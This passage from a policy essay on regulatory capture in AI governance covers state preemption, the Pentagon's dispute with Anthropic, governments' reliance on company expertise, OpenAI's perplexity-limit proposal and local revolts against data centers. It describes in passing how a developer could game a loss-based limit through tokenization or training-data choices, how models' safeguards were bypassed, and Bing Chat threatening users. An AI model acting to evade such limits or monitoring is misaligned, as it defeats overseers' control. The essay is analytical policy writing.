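President Trump then tried without Congress, signing an executive order in December 2025 that set up a Justice Department task force to sue states over their AI laws. The order also directed the Commerce Department to list the state laws it considered burdensome, and threatened states that had such laws with the loss of some broadband money. Carpenter and Moss consider deregulation by an agency more likely to be capture than deregulation by elected legislators, because voters have less say in it. The order moved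 federal policy toward what the companies wanted, but it is less clear that they caused the move. David Sacks, who championed the order as the White House's AI czar, had been a technology investor. But the administration also believed it was in a race with China and objected to state rules on discrimination by algorithms, so it might have acted without any lobbying.

An executive order cannot repeal a state law, and states went on legislating. New York's governor signed the RAISE Act later that month, after negotiating changes to the version the legislature had passed. The maximum fine fell from $10 million to $1 million for a first violation, and from $30 million to $3 million for later ones. Companies had lobbied against the bill, so this could be weak capture, in which a useful law survives in a less useful form. But the governor also wanted New York's rules to resemble California's, which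 would explain some of the changes.

Whether a federal standard should override state laws was still unsettled in late 2026. The two AI networks fought over the question in the midterms, and the Democrats, who won both chambers, take control in January 2027. The override campaign is the strongest candidate for corrosive capture in American AI policy, but so far there is clearer evidence that the industry tried to capture policy than that it succeeded.

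### The Pentagon against Anthropic

Anthropic, one of the four developers with large Defense Department contracts, wanted assurances that the military would not use its model, Claude, for autonomous weapons or mass surveillance of Americans. The government refused any restrictions, and in early 2026 the Pentagon designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk, which also threatened its business with other defense contractors.

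The courts have split on the designations. In August 2026 a federal court in California found that one was unconstitutional retaliation for Anthropic's speech. In September an appeals court voted two to one to uphold a parallel designation made under a different law. The law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer reports in *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026) that the majority accepted the government's argument that Anthropic's ability to influence its own models was a security risk. Anthropic has asked the full court to rehear the case, and the ruling still stood in mid-November.

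Anthropic had money, contracts and access to senior officials, but policy still moved against it, which rules out capture by Anthropic. A rival might have benefited, since OpenAI announced its own agreement with the Pentagon within hours of the break. But that benefit would not prove capture unless OpenAI had worked to bring the designation about, and nobody has shown that it did.

The dispute shows that the American government will confront a leading AI developer. It is much weaker evidence that the government would limit AI, because the Pentagon punished Anthropic for insisting on restrictions. Other developers may conclude that they can lose the government's business by volunteering a safeguard.

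### Capture by the professions AI threatens

In *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025), the policy researcher Dean Ball argues that a single AI regulator created by Congress would give teachers, doctors, lawyers, banks and media companies one place to go to slow down a technology that threatens their incomes. They might win a rule requiring a licensed professional to review any AI work that competes with their own, as a bill in Nevada's Senate proposed. Ball also takes capture by AI developers seriously, but notes that technology companies have rarely lobbied for barriers against competitors in recent decades.

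Ball proposes letting the government authorize several competing private bodies to certify developers. Joining would be voluntary, and a developer that joined would be protected from lawsuits over its customers' misuse of its models.

Stigler's evidence supports Ball's fear. Railroads used weight limits against trucks, and many occupations have won licensing laws that keep competitors out. But professions don't need a central regulator to keep competitors out, as the Nevada bill shows, and Ball accepts that almost any regulation carries the risk of capture. Private certifiers would add another risk, because a certifier that needs developers to choose it has a reason to be lenient. Ball includes safeguards against such a race to the bottom, but some experts Wei and colleagues interviewed already doubted that AI auditors were independent.

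Any rules the professions win would mostly restrict how people use AI and leave companies free to train more capable models, but they could reduce the income that pays for the buildout. Doctors, teachers and lawyers live in every congressional district and already have associations that lobby for them, so they could become some of the industry's most effective opponents, with or without a central regulator.

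## Governments' reliance on AI companies for expertise

Officials who want to protect the public can adopt rules that suit an industry, even without being bribed or deceived, if they depend on that industry to tell them what the rules would do. *The Complexity of Regulatory Capture* (Shapiro, 2012) describes how this gap in information can produce capture. The gap is wide in AI because a few companies hold the most capable models and the records of how they were trained, and employ many of the people who understand both.

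### Complexity and capacity

McCarty (2013), in *Complexity, Capacity, and Capture*, argues that capture increases as policy becomes more complex and as regulators become less able to gather information themselves. He gives the example of the debate after the 2008 financial crisis, when some reformers wanted to break up the largest banks or separate commercial from investment banking. Congress instead left the industry's structure mostly intact and gave agencies more power to monitor it. Monitoring a complicated bank takes far more expertise than barring it from a line of business.

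By the same logic, officials would need the most help from AI companies when applying moderately strict limits. For example, if a rule lets a developer proceed only if its next model is safe, somebody has to judge whether it is. A pause takes little technical judgment once a government has decided on it.

Depending on AI companies for evidence can bias a regulator's decision or delay it. Suppose a model's true danger is 70 on a scale of 100, and its developer reports 50. A regulator with no evidence of its own may accept 50. If it runs accurate tests and gives them the same weight as the developer's report, it arrives at 60. If it knows that developers understate danger by 20 points, it can correct the report to 70 without any tests. But it seldom knows how far to correct, or whether this developer is being honest, so it may ask for more evidence and postpone the decision.

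Governments that keep companies at a distance can also lose access to expertise. *Democracy and Industry Capture of the Executive* describes an "expertise monopoly", in which few people outside a company know enough to give the advice its chemists can. In *Regulatory Capture and Quality*, Tai models a regulator that is open to influence, which gives the industry a reason to produce useful information. If that regulator were immune to influence, it could end up knowing less.

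### Identity, status and relationships

Kwak (2014), in *Cultural Capture and the Financial Crisis*, asks why American bank regulators so often sided with banks before 2008, even when many others objected. In 2003 one agency received more than 2,700 comments on two proposals to override state laws. Most of the individually written letters opposed the proposals, but the agency kept the core of its plan. Kwak thinks many regulators sincerely believed that deregulation served the public, and he uses the term "cultural capture" for the process that helped form these beliefs.

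Identity, status and relationships affect whose views officials trust. People trust those they see as members of their own group. When a bank executive in 2010 mistook an official from the bank's regulator for a member of the new consumer protection team, the official replied, "No, I'm one of you." People also defer to status, even when it is meaningless. In one experiment, researchers labeled some participants "stars", supposedly for doing well on a trivia quiz, and other players offered them more money. And officials give more weight to the views of people they know socially.

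Kwak concedes that cultural capture is usually impossible to prove, because an official who agrees with an industry may simply have found its arguments convincing. Identity can also work against an industry, since people who join the US Environmental Protection Agency often want to protect the environment from companies. Government AI institutes may be more like that agency than like the bank regulators, because many of their researchers entered the field out of worry about AI. But they share that worry, and often a professional circle, with safety researchers at AI companies. They may distrust a company's sales pitch and still accept its safety team's view of which dangers matter and how to test for them.

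### How companies' answers shape the options

To regulate frontier AI, a government has to find out what models can do and what can be measured. Companies answer from the tests they have run and chosen to disclose. Officials then turn those answers into definitions and thresholds, and may never draft a rule that depends on something nobody knows how to measure.

In February 2023, Microsoft's Bing Chat threatened some users. Casper and colleagues point out that Microsoft fixed the product but never published an account of the choices that had led to the problem. They also warn that evidence is skewed toward harms that are easy to test in a laboratory, so policymakers who wait for evidence will neglect other harms.

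California's experience shows how a gap in disclosure can weaken a law. SB 53, which the governor signed in September 2025, defines a frontier model as one trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve* (Faisal, 2026) reports that in December 2026 Anthropic disclosed that most of the Claude models it had released that year used less. Outside estimates had been much higher. If Anthropic's count covers all the training that the law counts, some of the world's most capable models fall outside the law's definition.

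In *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy*, Bommasani, Singer and colleagues (2025) recognised that a threshold might fail and advised the state to prepare to replace its metrics as well as update the numbers. But officials can't tell when a metric needs replacing unless companies give them the figures.

### Access to unreleased models

At the first international AI summit, held at Bletchley Park in England in November 2023, leading developers agreed that governments could test their models before release. Britain's AI Security Institute does much of this testing, but no British law entitles it to access unreleased models. In April 2024 Politico reported that only Google DeepMind had given the institute anything close to the access it expected.

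The American counterpart, now called the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, signed voluntary agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic in August 2024. Later that year the two institutes jointly tested a new model from each company. The American institute had a budget of about $10 million that year, while Britain had given its institute an initial £100 million.

When companies give an institute access voluntarily, it has a reason to be tactful, because a company it embarrasses could share less next time. Limited access can also weaken testing. If testers can't turn off a model's refusals of dangerous requests, they may miss abilities that a determined user would eventually bring out.

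The European Union has taken a different legal approach. Its AI Act lets the European Commission demand information about a general-purpose model, evaluate the model itself and fine a developer that refuses. These powers took effect only in August 2026, so it is too early to say how much the Commission will learn from them. But they show that a government with enough market power can make access compulsory.

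### Staff, summits and standards

Governments also get expertise by hiring from the industry. Geoffrey Irving, the British institute's chief scientist, had worked at OpenAI and Google DeepMind. Paul Christiano had led a research team at OpenAI before he became head of AI safety at the American institute. Others moved from government to industry. Elizabeth Kelly, the American institute's first director, joined Anthropic in 2025. Rishi Sunak, who had hosted the Bletchley summit as prime minister, became an adviser to the company the same year.

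None of these moves proves that anyone changed a policy to please a company. Kwak cites a New York Times report that 148 former employees of American financial regulators registered as lobbyists between 2009 and mid-2010. He thought such moves were so normal that regulators could easily imagine themselves representing the industry. But without similar moves between industry and government, the AI institutes would have struggled to find people who could test a frontier model.

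Companies have had a prominent place at AI summits from the start. Matt Clifford, a technology investor, helped lead Britain's preparations for the Bletchley summit. At the Seoul summit in May 2024, 16 companies promised to publish thresholds beyond which a model's risks would be intolerable, but each company would set its own. *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Sam Altman called for shared standards for frontier AI when he addressed the UN Security Council in September 2026. Governments seldom publish who advises their delegations between such meetings, so the public sees little of the advice companies give in private.

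Companies also help write the technical rules. Independent experts led the drafting of the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI, with input from nearly 1,000 people and organizations. But model developers also had separate workshops with the drafters, which Corporate Europe Observatory, a group that monitors lobbying, called privileged access. The final code, published in July 2025, still committed signatories with the most capable models to assessing and reducing severe risks, and Meta refused to sign it.

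In the United States, developers have taken on more of the drafting. *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes Altman as saying that labs agreed under the White House Accords to establish safety standards and best practices. OpenAI presented its best-known proposal as a step toward that goal.

### OpenAI's proposal to limit AI by perplexity

On November 22, 2026, OpenAI's chief scientist, Pachocki, argued in *Perplexity and Intelligence* that developers should use a common yardstick for AI progress by comparing their models' perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts text.

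A language model handles text as tokens, which are words or parts of words. Before each token, it assigns a probability to everything that could come next. If *pᵢ* is the probability it gave to the token that actually came next, its loss over *N* tokens is

*L* = −(1/*N*) × Σ ln *pᵢ*,

and its perplexity is *e* raised to the power *L*. Suppose a model gives the correct tokens in a four-token text probabilities of 1/2, 1/4, 1/2 and 1/4. Its loss is 1.04 and its perplexity is about 2.8, as if it had been choosing each time among 2.8 equally likely tokens. A better predictor has a lower score.

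Developers take this measurement after pretraining, in which a model learns to predict huge amounts of text. The measurement leaves out reinforcement learning, a later stage that rewards the model for completing tasks well.

Pachocki published OpenAI's previously secret scores. In *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, an analysis for the evaluation group METR, Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026) found that loss fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 to early 2026 and by 0.156 a year since then, seven times as fast. The figures cover 13 models and come from a test on OpenAI's code. Mowshowitz notes that the test set was small and that the philosopher Toby Ord suspected the measurement had produced the curve's shape.

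Pachocki expects "further transformative capabilities" once loss reaches about 0.68 to 0.70. He proposed that developers agree on a limit, based on perplexity and other measurements, and not cross it until they can understand and monitor their models well enough. Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, endorsed such limits eight days later in OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*. Constantin points out that they did not say where the first limit should be, who would check compliance or what would happen to a company that broke it.

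### How a developer could get around the limit

A developer could change its score by changing how its model splits text into tokens, without changing what the model can do. On the day Pachocki's article appeared, *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but* (Davidmanheim, 2026) pointed out that Anthropic splits text into more tokens per word than OpenAI does. Suppose two models predict a passage equally well, each with a total loss of 120. If one splits the passage into 120 tokens and the other into 160, their losses per token are 1 and 0.75. Only the second model would break a rule against going below 0.8.

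Dividing the total loss by the number of characters would fix this problem. But a developer could also remove from its training data the kind of text that appears in the test, so that the model predicted that text badly and stayed within the limit.

Anthropic's chief science officer, Kaplan (2026), replied to Pachocki on December 4 in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*. Kaplan called loss an excellent research tool but saw three drawbacks in using it as a limit. According to oaoage's Japanese summary, *Anthropic の研究* (2026), the drawbacks are that loss misses what reinforcement learning adds, that developers can shift it through their choice of training setup and test format, and that a limit on it would push them toward more reinforcement learning, which may be more dangerous.

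Kaplan supported the first of these with figures on OpenAI's models. The capability scores come from Anthropic's internal version of an index created by the research group Epoch AI.

| Model | Pretraining loss | Capability score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | about 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | about 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | about 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | about 0.876 | 137 |

A limit at 0.89 would have stopped GPT-4.5 and allowed o3, although o3 was more capable. According to *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026), Anthropic also warned that labs held at a limit could use the time to find better ways to train models.

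The limit could still slow progress despite these objections. Ivanov estimated in *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%* that open-weight models with the same perplexity have gained capability about half as fast as the best open-weight models overall (range 35% to 75%). If the same held for the leading closed models, a strict limit on perplexity could cut the pace of progress by up to about half. Ivanov doubts that the result would transfer neatly, particularly if a limit led developers to put all their effort into other methods.

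### Who could check the numbers

Both the measure and its most prominent critique came from companies that would be subject to the limit. A crude limit on loss per token would make Anthropic's models look closer to the limit than OpenAI's, which gave Anthropic a reason to object. OpenAI gave competitors useful information by publishing its scores, which is some evidence that it was serious about the proposal.

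People outside the AI companies had raised the main objections before Kaplan did. Almost two years earlier, Caputo (2025) warned in *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier* that governments were basing their rules on the scale of pretraining just as companies turned to other methods. Four days before Kaplan, Mowshowitz wrote that perplexity missed at least half of what mattered and was hard to compare across companies. The critique is more credible because people with different interests agreed on it.

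Only the companies had the data, so a government trying to decide between Pachocki and Kaplan could not have repeated either company's measurements. Ivanov had to use open-weight models instead. Only the slopes of the two companies' loss curves can be compared, because each company tested its models on its own code.

Kaplan's alternative would combine a capability index, tests of whether models can evade monitoring, and a measure of how much AI speeds up AI research. According to Faisal, Kaplan also wants outside auditors to work inside the labs and verify the results. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* promises evaluators access comparable to that of its internal risk teams. This would reduce the problem of trust, although Anthropic would still decide whom to admit.

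The exchange also focused attention on which measurement should trigger a limit, a question that matters only if developers keep advancing from one threshold to the next. A fixed-length pause or a cap on the number of chips would not require measuring a model's intelligence, but governments may consider such options less if companies supply most of the detailed proposals.

### Knowledge from outside the companies

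Government institutes have published unfavourable findings about AI companies' models despite depending on those companies. In May 2024 the British institute reported that basic tricks could defeat the safeguards of all five models it had tested, though it did not name them. In December 2025 it reported that it had found ways around the safeguards of every system it had tested.

Private evaluators can be just as blunt. In October 2026 METR reviewed Anthropic's claim that its models posed a low risk of catastrophe through misalignment, meaning pursuit of goals their developers did not intend. METR's best guess was that the claim was right, but mainly because the models weren't capable enough to cause one. It called Anthropic's risk report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment". It also thought Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested, based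 on examples that readers can't judge because the public version leaves them out.

Scientific panels give governments another source of advice. The International AI Safety Report, led by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, draws on about 100 experts and a panel nominated by some 30 countries and several international organizations. In August 2025 the UN General Assembly created a separate 40-member scientific panel on AI, whose members must disclose conflicts of interest. Both mostly assess existing research, so they can correct a company's interpretation of published evidence more easily than they can discover evidence the company did not publish.

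Academic advice isn't always independent of the industry either. Fei-Fei Li, who co-led the California report, and Percy Liang, one of its senior advisers, both appear on Casper and colleagues' list of researchers with company ties. The report still recommended independent testing, whistleblower protections and more disclosure by companies, which is hard to explain as a favor to the industry.

China's government relies less on companies' goodwill. Since 2023 it has required many public AI services to pass a security assessment before launch, and officials have tested how models answer politically sensitive questions. State-backed laboratories also study frontier risks. But the security assessments have focused largely on content, and Chinese companies help draft national AI standards, so the government still needs outside expertise even though it can compel access.

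### Bias and delay

Relying on AI companies for expertise probably biases the details of governments' positions more than their direction. At the Paris summit in February 2025, the United States and Britain refused to sign a declaration that about 60 countries supported, although their institutes had some of the best access to frontier models. The EU relied on many of the same companies for information and still adopted binding rules. Elections, ideology and the hope of attracting investment explain those differences better than technical advice does. But whether a limit works can depend on its details, as California's threshold shows.

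Delay is a more serious problem for international agreements because countries signing a treaty have to trust one another's measurements from the start, while a government can pass a rough domestic rule and correct it later. If OpenAI and Anthropic can't directly compare a basic measure of their models, American and Chinese inspectors would have a much harder time. Officials who recognize this may reasonably hold off on an agreement they would otherwise support.

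Governments' dependence on AI companies contributes to lock-in only if the knowledge gap between them keeps growing. It may well be growing, because companies increasingly use unreleased models to build the next ones. But governments had almost no ability to test frontier models before 2023 and now have some. A legal right to test unreleased models would help them catch up, though developers might resist it to protect their trade secrets.

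## Backlash: when a buildout weakens its own support

Anyone can see a data center being built, whereas officials need an AI company's help to judge a model it has not released. As construction has spread, so has opposition from people who live nearby, worry about their electricity bills or object to the tax breaks. Political scientists call it self-undermining feedback when a policy weakens its own political support. The term fits a tax break for data centers exactly, but it fits the buildout more loosely because companies decided on most of it themselves.

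### How a policy makes enemies

In 2015 the political scientists Alan Jacobs and Kent Weaver described three ways a policy can weaken its own support. It may impose unexpected losses on an organized group that already has the staff and money to fight back. Politicians looking for votes may draw attention to the losses a policy causes, because voters mind a loss more than they value an equal gain. Opponents may also find more alternatives to propose.

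Voters' dislike of losses can turn them against a project that leaves them better off. Suppose a data center's tax payments save each household $80 a year, while its demand for power adds $60 to their electricity bills, for a net gain of $20. If people feel a loss twice as strongly as a gain, the $60 weighs as much as $120, and the project feels like a loss of $40, so a challenger can win votes by talking about the bills.

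Discontent with a policy achieves little unless its opponents can propose an alternative. In 2017 Republicans failed to repeal the Affordable Care Act, President Obama's health insurance law, partly because they could not agree on a replacement that would keep millions of people insured. People who lose from a policy have a reason to look for alternatives, and they can find one much more easily if another town or country has already tried it.

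### How the EU turned against food-based biofuels

European governments promoted biofuels as a way to cut emissions, reduce oil imports and support farmers, so farmers, manufacturers and environmental groups all came to back the policy. A 2009 EU law required renewable sources to supply 10% of transport energy by 2020, and most people expected biofuels to provide the bulk of it.

Scientists were already warning about indirect land-use change. If European farmers grow fuel on fields that used to produce food, farmers elsewhere may clear forest to grow the missing food, which releases carbon. The 2009 law did not count these emissions, but it required the European Commission to report on them by 2010. According to *Seven years' biofuels deliberations teaches us 'put quality before quantity'* by Transport & Environment, which had campaigned on the issue, the research showed that many biofuels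 were bad for the climate, especially biodiesel, which made up 70% of EU biofuel consumption.

In October 2012 the Commission proposed limiting food-based biofuels to 5% of transport energy. Kupzok (2015), in *The Fragility of Norms*, calls the change puzzling because it went against the powerful economic and national interests behind the original policy. Governments and the European Parliament took another two and a half years to agree on a limit of 7%.

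Skogstad (2017), in *Policy Feedback and Self-Reinforcing and Self-Undermining Processes in EU Biofuels Policy*, attributes the shift after 2009 partly to growing knowledge of the environmental damage. The EU's scheduled reviews gave critics a chance to use that knowledge, while its need for consensus among several institutions helped both sustain and undermine the policy. Companies and politicians also promote AI on several grounds, including growth, science and national security. Evidence against one of these grounds could drive away the people who supported AI because of it, though the biofuels case suggests that the policy might shrink without ending.

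### What data centers do to electricity bills

A new data center can lower other customers' electricity prices or raise them. Suppose a utility has fixed costs of $600 million a year and sells 10 million megawatt-hours, which cost it $50 each to generate or buy. To cover its costs, it has to charge an average of $110 per megawatt-hour, of which $60 goes to fixed costs and $50 to power. A data center then buys another 2 million megawatt-hours. If power still costs $50, the average price falls to $100, because spreading the fixed costs over more sales reduces them to $50 per megawatt-hour. If the extra demand pushes the cost of power up to $70, the average price rises to $120.

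Researchers disagree about which effect has been larger. *Have Data Centers Raised Your Electric Bill?* (Watten, Bistline and Blanford, 2026) estimates that data centers lowered prices. Two other papers, from MIT and the Federal Reserve Bank of Dallas, found increases (EconoTimes, *MIT Paper Estimates Data Centers Raised U.S. Residential Power Rates 2.1%*, 2026). Nordqvist (2026), in *Data centers had different effects on industrial and household power prices*, reports on a study of 42 utilities by researchers at Harvard and the University of Pennsylvania. Zhou, Xia and colleagues (2026), in *Data-center growth impacts household electricity costs more through wholesale prices*, modeled how 371 announced projects would affect prices in Texas.

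| Research | Prices covered | Estimated effect of data centers |
|---|---|---|
| Watten and colleagues | US households, 2019–2024 | 6% lower |
| MIT | US households, 2010–2024 | 2.1% higher |
| Dallas Fed | US wholesale market, by 2025 | 6.9% higher |
| Harvard and Pennsylvania | Households, 2020–2025 | 0.17 cents per kilowatt-hour higher |
| Harvard and Pennsylvania | Industrial customers, 2020–2025 | 0.54 cents per kilowatt-hour higher |
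| Zhou and colleagues | Texas households, with the new projects | 1.64 cents per kilowatt-hour higher in one modeled case |

Companies may choose states where they expect power to stay cheap, which would make data centers look better for customers than they are. Watten and colleagues tried to correct for this using the miles of interstate highway planned for each state in 1947, which should not otherwise affect power prices but predict where data centers went only fairly weakly. The researchers warn that a supply shortage could reverse their result. Two of the three work for the Electric Power Research Institute, which gets much of its funding from utilities.

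The increases so far seem too small to explain much of the anger over bills. The increase in the Harvard and Pennsylvania estimate would add $1.70 a month for a household that uses 1,000 kilowatt-hours, and accounts for about 4% of the rise in household prices over the period. The projected increase in Texas would add $16.40, nearly ten times as much. But in the Texas model, allowing new gas plants near the data centers cuts the increase to 0.92 cents per kilowatt-hour, or $9.20 a month for the same household.

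AI accounts for only part of data centers' effect on prices, because data centers also run websites, video streaming and ordinary business software. The Harvard and Pennsylvania researchers found a clear price increase from data centers that rent space to other businesses, but not from the big technology companies' own. Prices have also risen for other reasons. Watten and colleagues trace most of California's nearly 40% price increase to the cost of wildfires. *The Effects of Load Growth on Electricity Prices in the United States*, a Columbia University review, concludes that regional factors, and not growing demand alone, pushed average prices up faster than inflation in 2025.

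Averages can understate the losses of the people hit hardest. CBS News' *Rising energy costs from AI data centers* describes a study in which lower-income rural households bore a disproportionate share of the costs. Manufacturers fit Jacobs and Weaver's account of organized losers better than households do, because manufacturers' electricity prices rose about three times as much per kilowatt-hour as households' did, and they already have lobbyists.

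Many people suspect that AI is raising their electricity bills, whatever the size of the effect. According to USAFacts' *Are AI data centers driving up your electric bill?* (2026), Google searches for electricity prices hit a record in March 2026, and more than one in ten of those searches also mentioned AI.

### Moratoria, blocked projects and tax breaks

Politicians have responded to the backlash. On September 21, 2026, six weeks before the election, Texas Governor Greg Abbott told the state's environmental regulator to halt data-center permits. Abbott still lost to Gina Hinojosa, a Democrat who blamed him for the speed of construction and promised a moratorium. Stanciuc (2026) reports in *Data centres lost 40 of 41 US ballot votes* that the moratorium would last until the state passed laws on water, electricity, air and property rights. Ruddock (2026) notes in *Data Centers Were on the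 Ballot Across the US, and They Lost* that the governors-elect of Georgia and Maine have also called for a pause in construction.

Democrats gained ground across much of the country in 2026, so these victories don't show that data centers decided any race. But a Republican incumbent and a Democratic challenger both thought it wise to promise less construction. Goldman Sachs estimates that states likely to restrict data centers hold about 45% of planned US capacity.

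Governors can also block a moratorium. Janet Mills, Maine's outgoing governor, vetoed a statewide one earlier in 2026. According to MultiState, a firm that tracks state legislation, communities around the country then turned to ballot measures.

Local opposition has stopped some projects and delayed many more. Data Center Watch, which tracks such disputes, counted $18 billion of projects blocked and $46 billion delayed between May 2024 and March 2025. Delayed projects may still go ahead, and developers sometimes abandon projects for other reasons. In June 2026 voters in Monterey Park, near Los Angeles, banned data centers by 86% to 14%. CP&DR's *June 2, 2026 Ballot Measure Results* (2026) reports that the ban blocked at least one project that was almost ready to build. In Piqua, Ohio, where Meta plans a $1 billion data center, residents voted in November to recall the mayor and two city commissioners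 who had supported it.

Tax breaks have also become a target. Texas exempts data centers from sales tax, at a projected cost of nearly $3.3 billion, according to Good Jobs First, a group that tracks corporate subsidies. James Talarico, the state's Democratic senator-elect, wants to end the exemption. An organizer in El Paso told Ruddock that rural Texans saw the same politicians close their schools and give billions to data centers.

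A sales tax exemption for data centers costs more in lost revenue with every purchase, so it becomes easier to attack as the industry grows. But data center owners keep replacing their chips, so they still benefit from the exemption after construction ends. That gives them more reason to defend it than faster permits, which they no longer need.

### The November 2026 ballot measures

On November 3, 2026, voters in ten states decided 41 local measures on data centers, and 40 went against the data centers. Ohio had 21 of the measures and Illinois had seven. The table uses the count from *Voters favored limiting data center development* (Bonatesta, 2026), written for Ballotpedia, a site that tracks American elections.

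| What voters did | Measures | Where |
|---|---|---|
| Approved a full ban | 5 | Ohio (3), California, Florida |
| Approved a partial ban | 12 | Ohio (8), Kansas (3), Maine |
| Approved a six-month moratorium | 3 | Maine |
| Approved zoning rules | 2 | Ohio |
| Required voter approval for certain projects | 2 | Ohio, Wisconsin |
| Required financial guarantees from developers seeking tax breaks | 1 | Ohio |
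| Approved advisory statements against data centers | 2 | Illinois |
| Rejected advisory statements in favor of data centers | 7 | Illinois (5), New Jersey, Ohio |
| Refused to rezone land for data centers | 4 | Ohio |
| Refused to add data centers to a site's permitted uses | 1 | Nevada |
| Rejected terms for negotiating with a developer | 1 | Ohio |
| Rejected extra review of industrial projects, including data centers | 1 | North Dakota |

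The last row is the industry's only win. It came in Harwood, North Dakota, on a measure that also covered other kinds of development.

The partial bans either apply only to large data centers or allow narrow exceptions. *Map shows how data center measures fared across 10 states* (Trapnell, 2026) lists four Ohio towns that banned data centers using more than 25 megawatts. Trapnell also counts five outright bans in Ohio, while Bonatesta counts three, probably because they classify exceptions differently.

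Other totals vary because people counted different things. *Revolting Against Data Centers, Voters in Nearly 40 Towns Reject Projects* (Mahoney, 2026) cites Redbud Consulting's tracker, *Data Centers on the Ballot* (2026), which includes a measure only if the ballot question itself is about data centers. Bonatesta includes broader rules such as Harwood's. There are also fewer towns than measures because all four rezoning votes took place in Wilmington, Ohio. Ruddock's count of 13 states may include votes on other dates. Voters had decided six measures earlier in 2026, all against data centers, and three more votes were due in December.

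The 40-to-1 result overstates how much these votes restrict data centers, because nine of the 40 were advisory. Citizens started more than half of all the measures, and they are most likely to do so where opposition is already strong. But opposition does not seem limited to those towns. By Mahoney's count, 77% of the votes went against data centers, and in a national NBC exit poll 76% of voters said they would oppose a new one in their community. Voters approved 27 restrictions and rejected 13 measures that favored data centers, so they were not simply voting no to anything unfamiliar.

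The measures also show that opponents are finding more alternatives. Early in 2026, Ballotpedia's *Voters in at least five jurisdictions will decide ballot measures* counted only about five for the whole year. In April, 66% of voters in Port Washington, Wisconsin, approved a measure requiring a public vote on certain large tax-financing districts that cities use to attract data centers. Route Fifty's *Data centers hit the ballot this year* (2026) called it the first measure of its kind. Baustin (2026), in *California city on track to pass ballot measure banning data centers*, reports that Monterey Park's organizers hoped other cities would copy their ban. In Ohio, a campaign called Conserve Ohio then helped ten cities and villages propose charter restrictions, and all ten measures passed.

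### What Americans want from AI policy

Opposition to data centers coincides with broad support for regulating AI itself. The Pew Research Center and Gallup asked US adults more general questions before the fights over data centers peaked. An October 2026 Bowling Green State University poll, which Trapnell cites, covered only Ohio.

| Survey | Question, in brief | Answers |
|---|---|---|
| Pew, August 2024 | Over the next 20 years, will AI lead to more or fewer US jobs? | 64% fewer, 5% more |
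| Pew, August 2024 | Are you more worried that the government will go too far in regulating AI, or not far enough? | 58% not far enough, 21% too far |
| Gallup, April–May 2025 | Should the government keep AI safety rules even if development slows, or speed up development even if that means fewer rules? | 80% keep the rules, 9% speed up |
| Pew, June 2025 | Does the growing use of AI in daily life make you more concerned or more excited? | 50% concerned, 10% excited, most others equally both |
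| Bowling Green, October 2026 | Do you favor a temporary ban on building new data centers? | 71% in favor |

These answers show the direction of public opinion better than its strength. Gallup asked respondents about accepting slower development in exchange for safety rules, but slower development would not noticeably hurt most of them. Gallup didn't ask whether they would accept a pause that reduced the value of their pension fund, or whether they would vote for a candidate because of it.

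### From data centers to limits on frontier AI

Someone can oppose a data center without wanting to limit what runs inside it. The laws Hinojosa wants before lifting her moratorium concern water, electricity, air and property, so a developer could comply with all of them and still train any model it liked.

A local ban may also just move construction. While Monterey Park was banning data centers, one was nearing completion in Vernon, also in Los Angeles County. Suppose the states Goldman Sachs refers to, which have 45% of the country's planned capacity, blocked half of theirs, and developers rebuilt 80% of the blocked capacity elsewhere in the country. The country would lose 45% × 50% × 20% = 4.5% of its planned capacity. The loss would grow if bans spread so widely that developers ran out of sites with enough power, and moving a project takes time even when sites are available.

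Companies can try to buy off anger over electricity bills. In March 2026 seven large technology companies signed a White House pledge to protect electricity customers, and more than 300 organizations have since joined. Anthropic has promised to cover price increases caused by its data centers. Companies could afford to keep such promises. American households use roughly 1.5 billion megawatt-hours a year. Even if all of them paid the extra $1.70 per megawatt-hour that the Harvard and Pennsylvania researchers estimated, refunding it would cost about $2.6 billion, or less than 0.4% of what Amazon, Alphabet, Microsoft and Meta plan to spend in 2026. If all households faced the increase projected for Texas, refunding it would cost about $25 billion, or just over 3%.

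Money works less well on other objections. *Data centers were on the ballot, and voters sent unmistakable message* (Betz, 2026) lists local control and the speed of AI's expansion among voters' concerns, along with electricity costs. A refund doesn't address the first two. But a company that pays for a new school as well as the power lines might turn some opponents into defenders.

Some politicians have linked opposition to data centers with wider concerns about AI. In December 2025 Senator Bernie Sanders called for a national moratorium on new AI data centers as a way to slow AI down, arguing that it was moving too fast for democracy to keep up. After the midterms, Representative Greg Casar of Texas, who chairs the Congressional Progressive Caucus, described the revolt against data centers as the "early tremor of a much bigger AI earthquake". Others, such as Michigan's senator-elect, Abdul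 El-Sayed, have focused more on linking data centers to the cost of living, although El-Sayed also wants federal regulation of the industry.

A coalition doesn't need a shared motive. Liberals and conservatives, for example, allied to deregulate trucking for different reasons. People worried about advanced AI and people worried about their water could both vote for a moratorium on very large data centers, and a strict one might affect frontier developers. One Texas site under construction, Nexus Hubbard, would draw 6,400 megawatts and mostly serve Anthropic. This alliance would probably weaken over a rule on testing models, which wouldn't help people who live near a data center. It could also break up as soon as those residents got what they wanted.

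A moratorium on construction could even help AI companies that already have data centers. They would face less competition from newcomers, and their capacity would become more valuable. A company that had finished most of its building might come to support it, much as Stigler's oil refiners preferred import quotas to cash subsidies.

### Whether opposition grows with the industry

The lock-in argument's fourth premise is that resistance to limits grows faster than governments' capacity to impose them. Public support for limits is part of that capacity, so if each new data center creates opponents as well as defenders, it increases both the capacity and the resistance.

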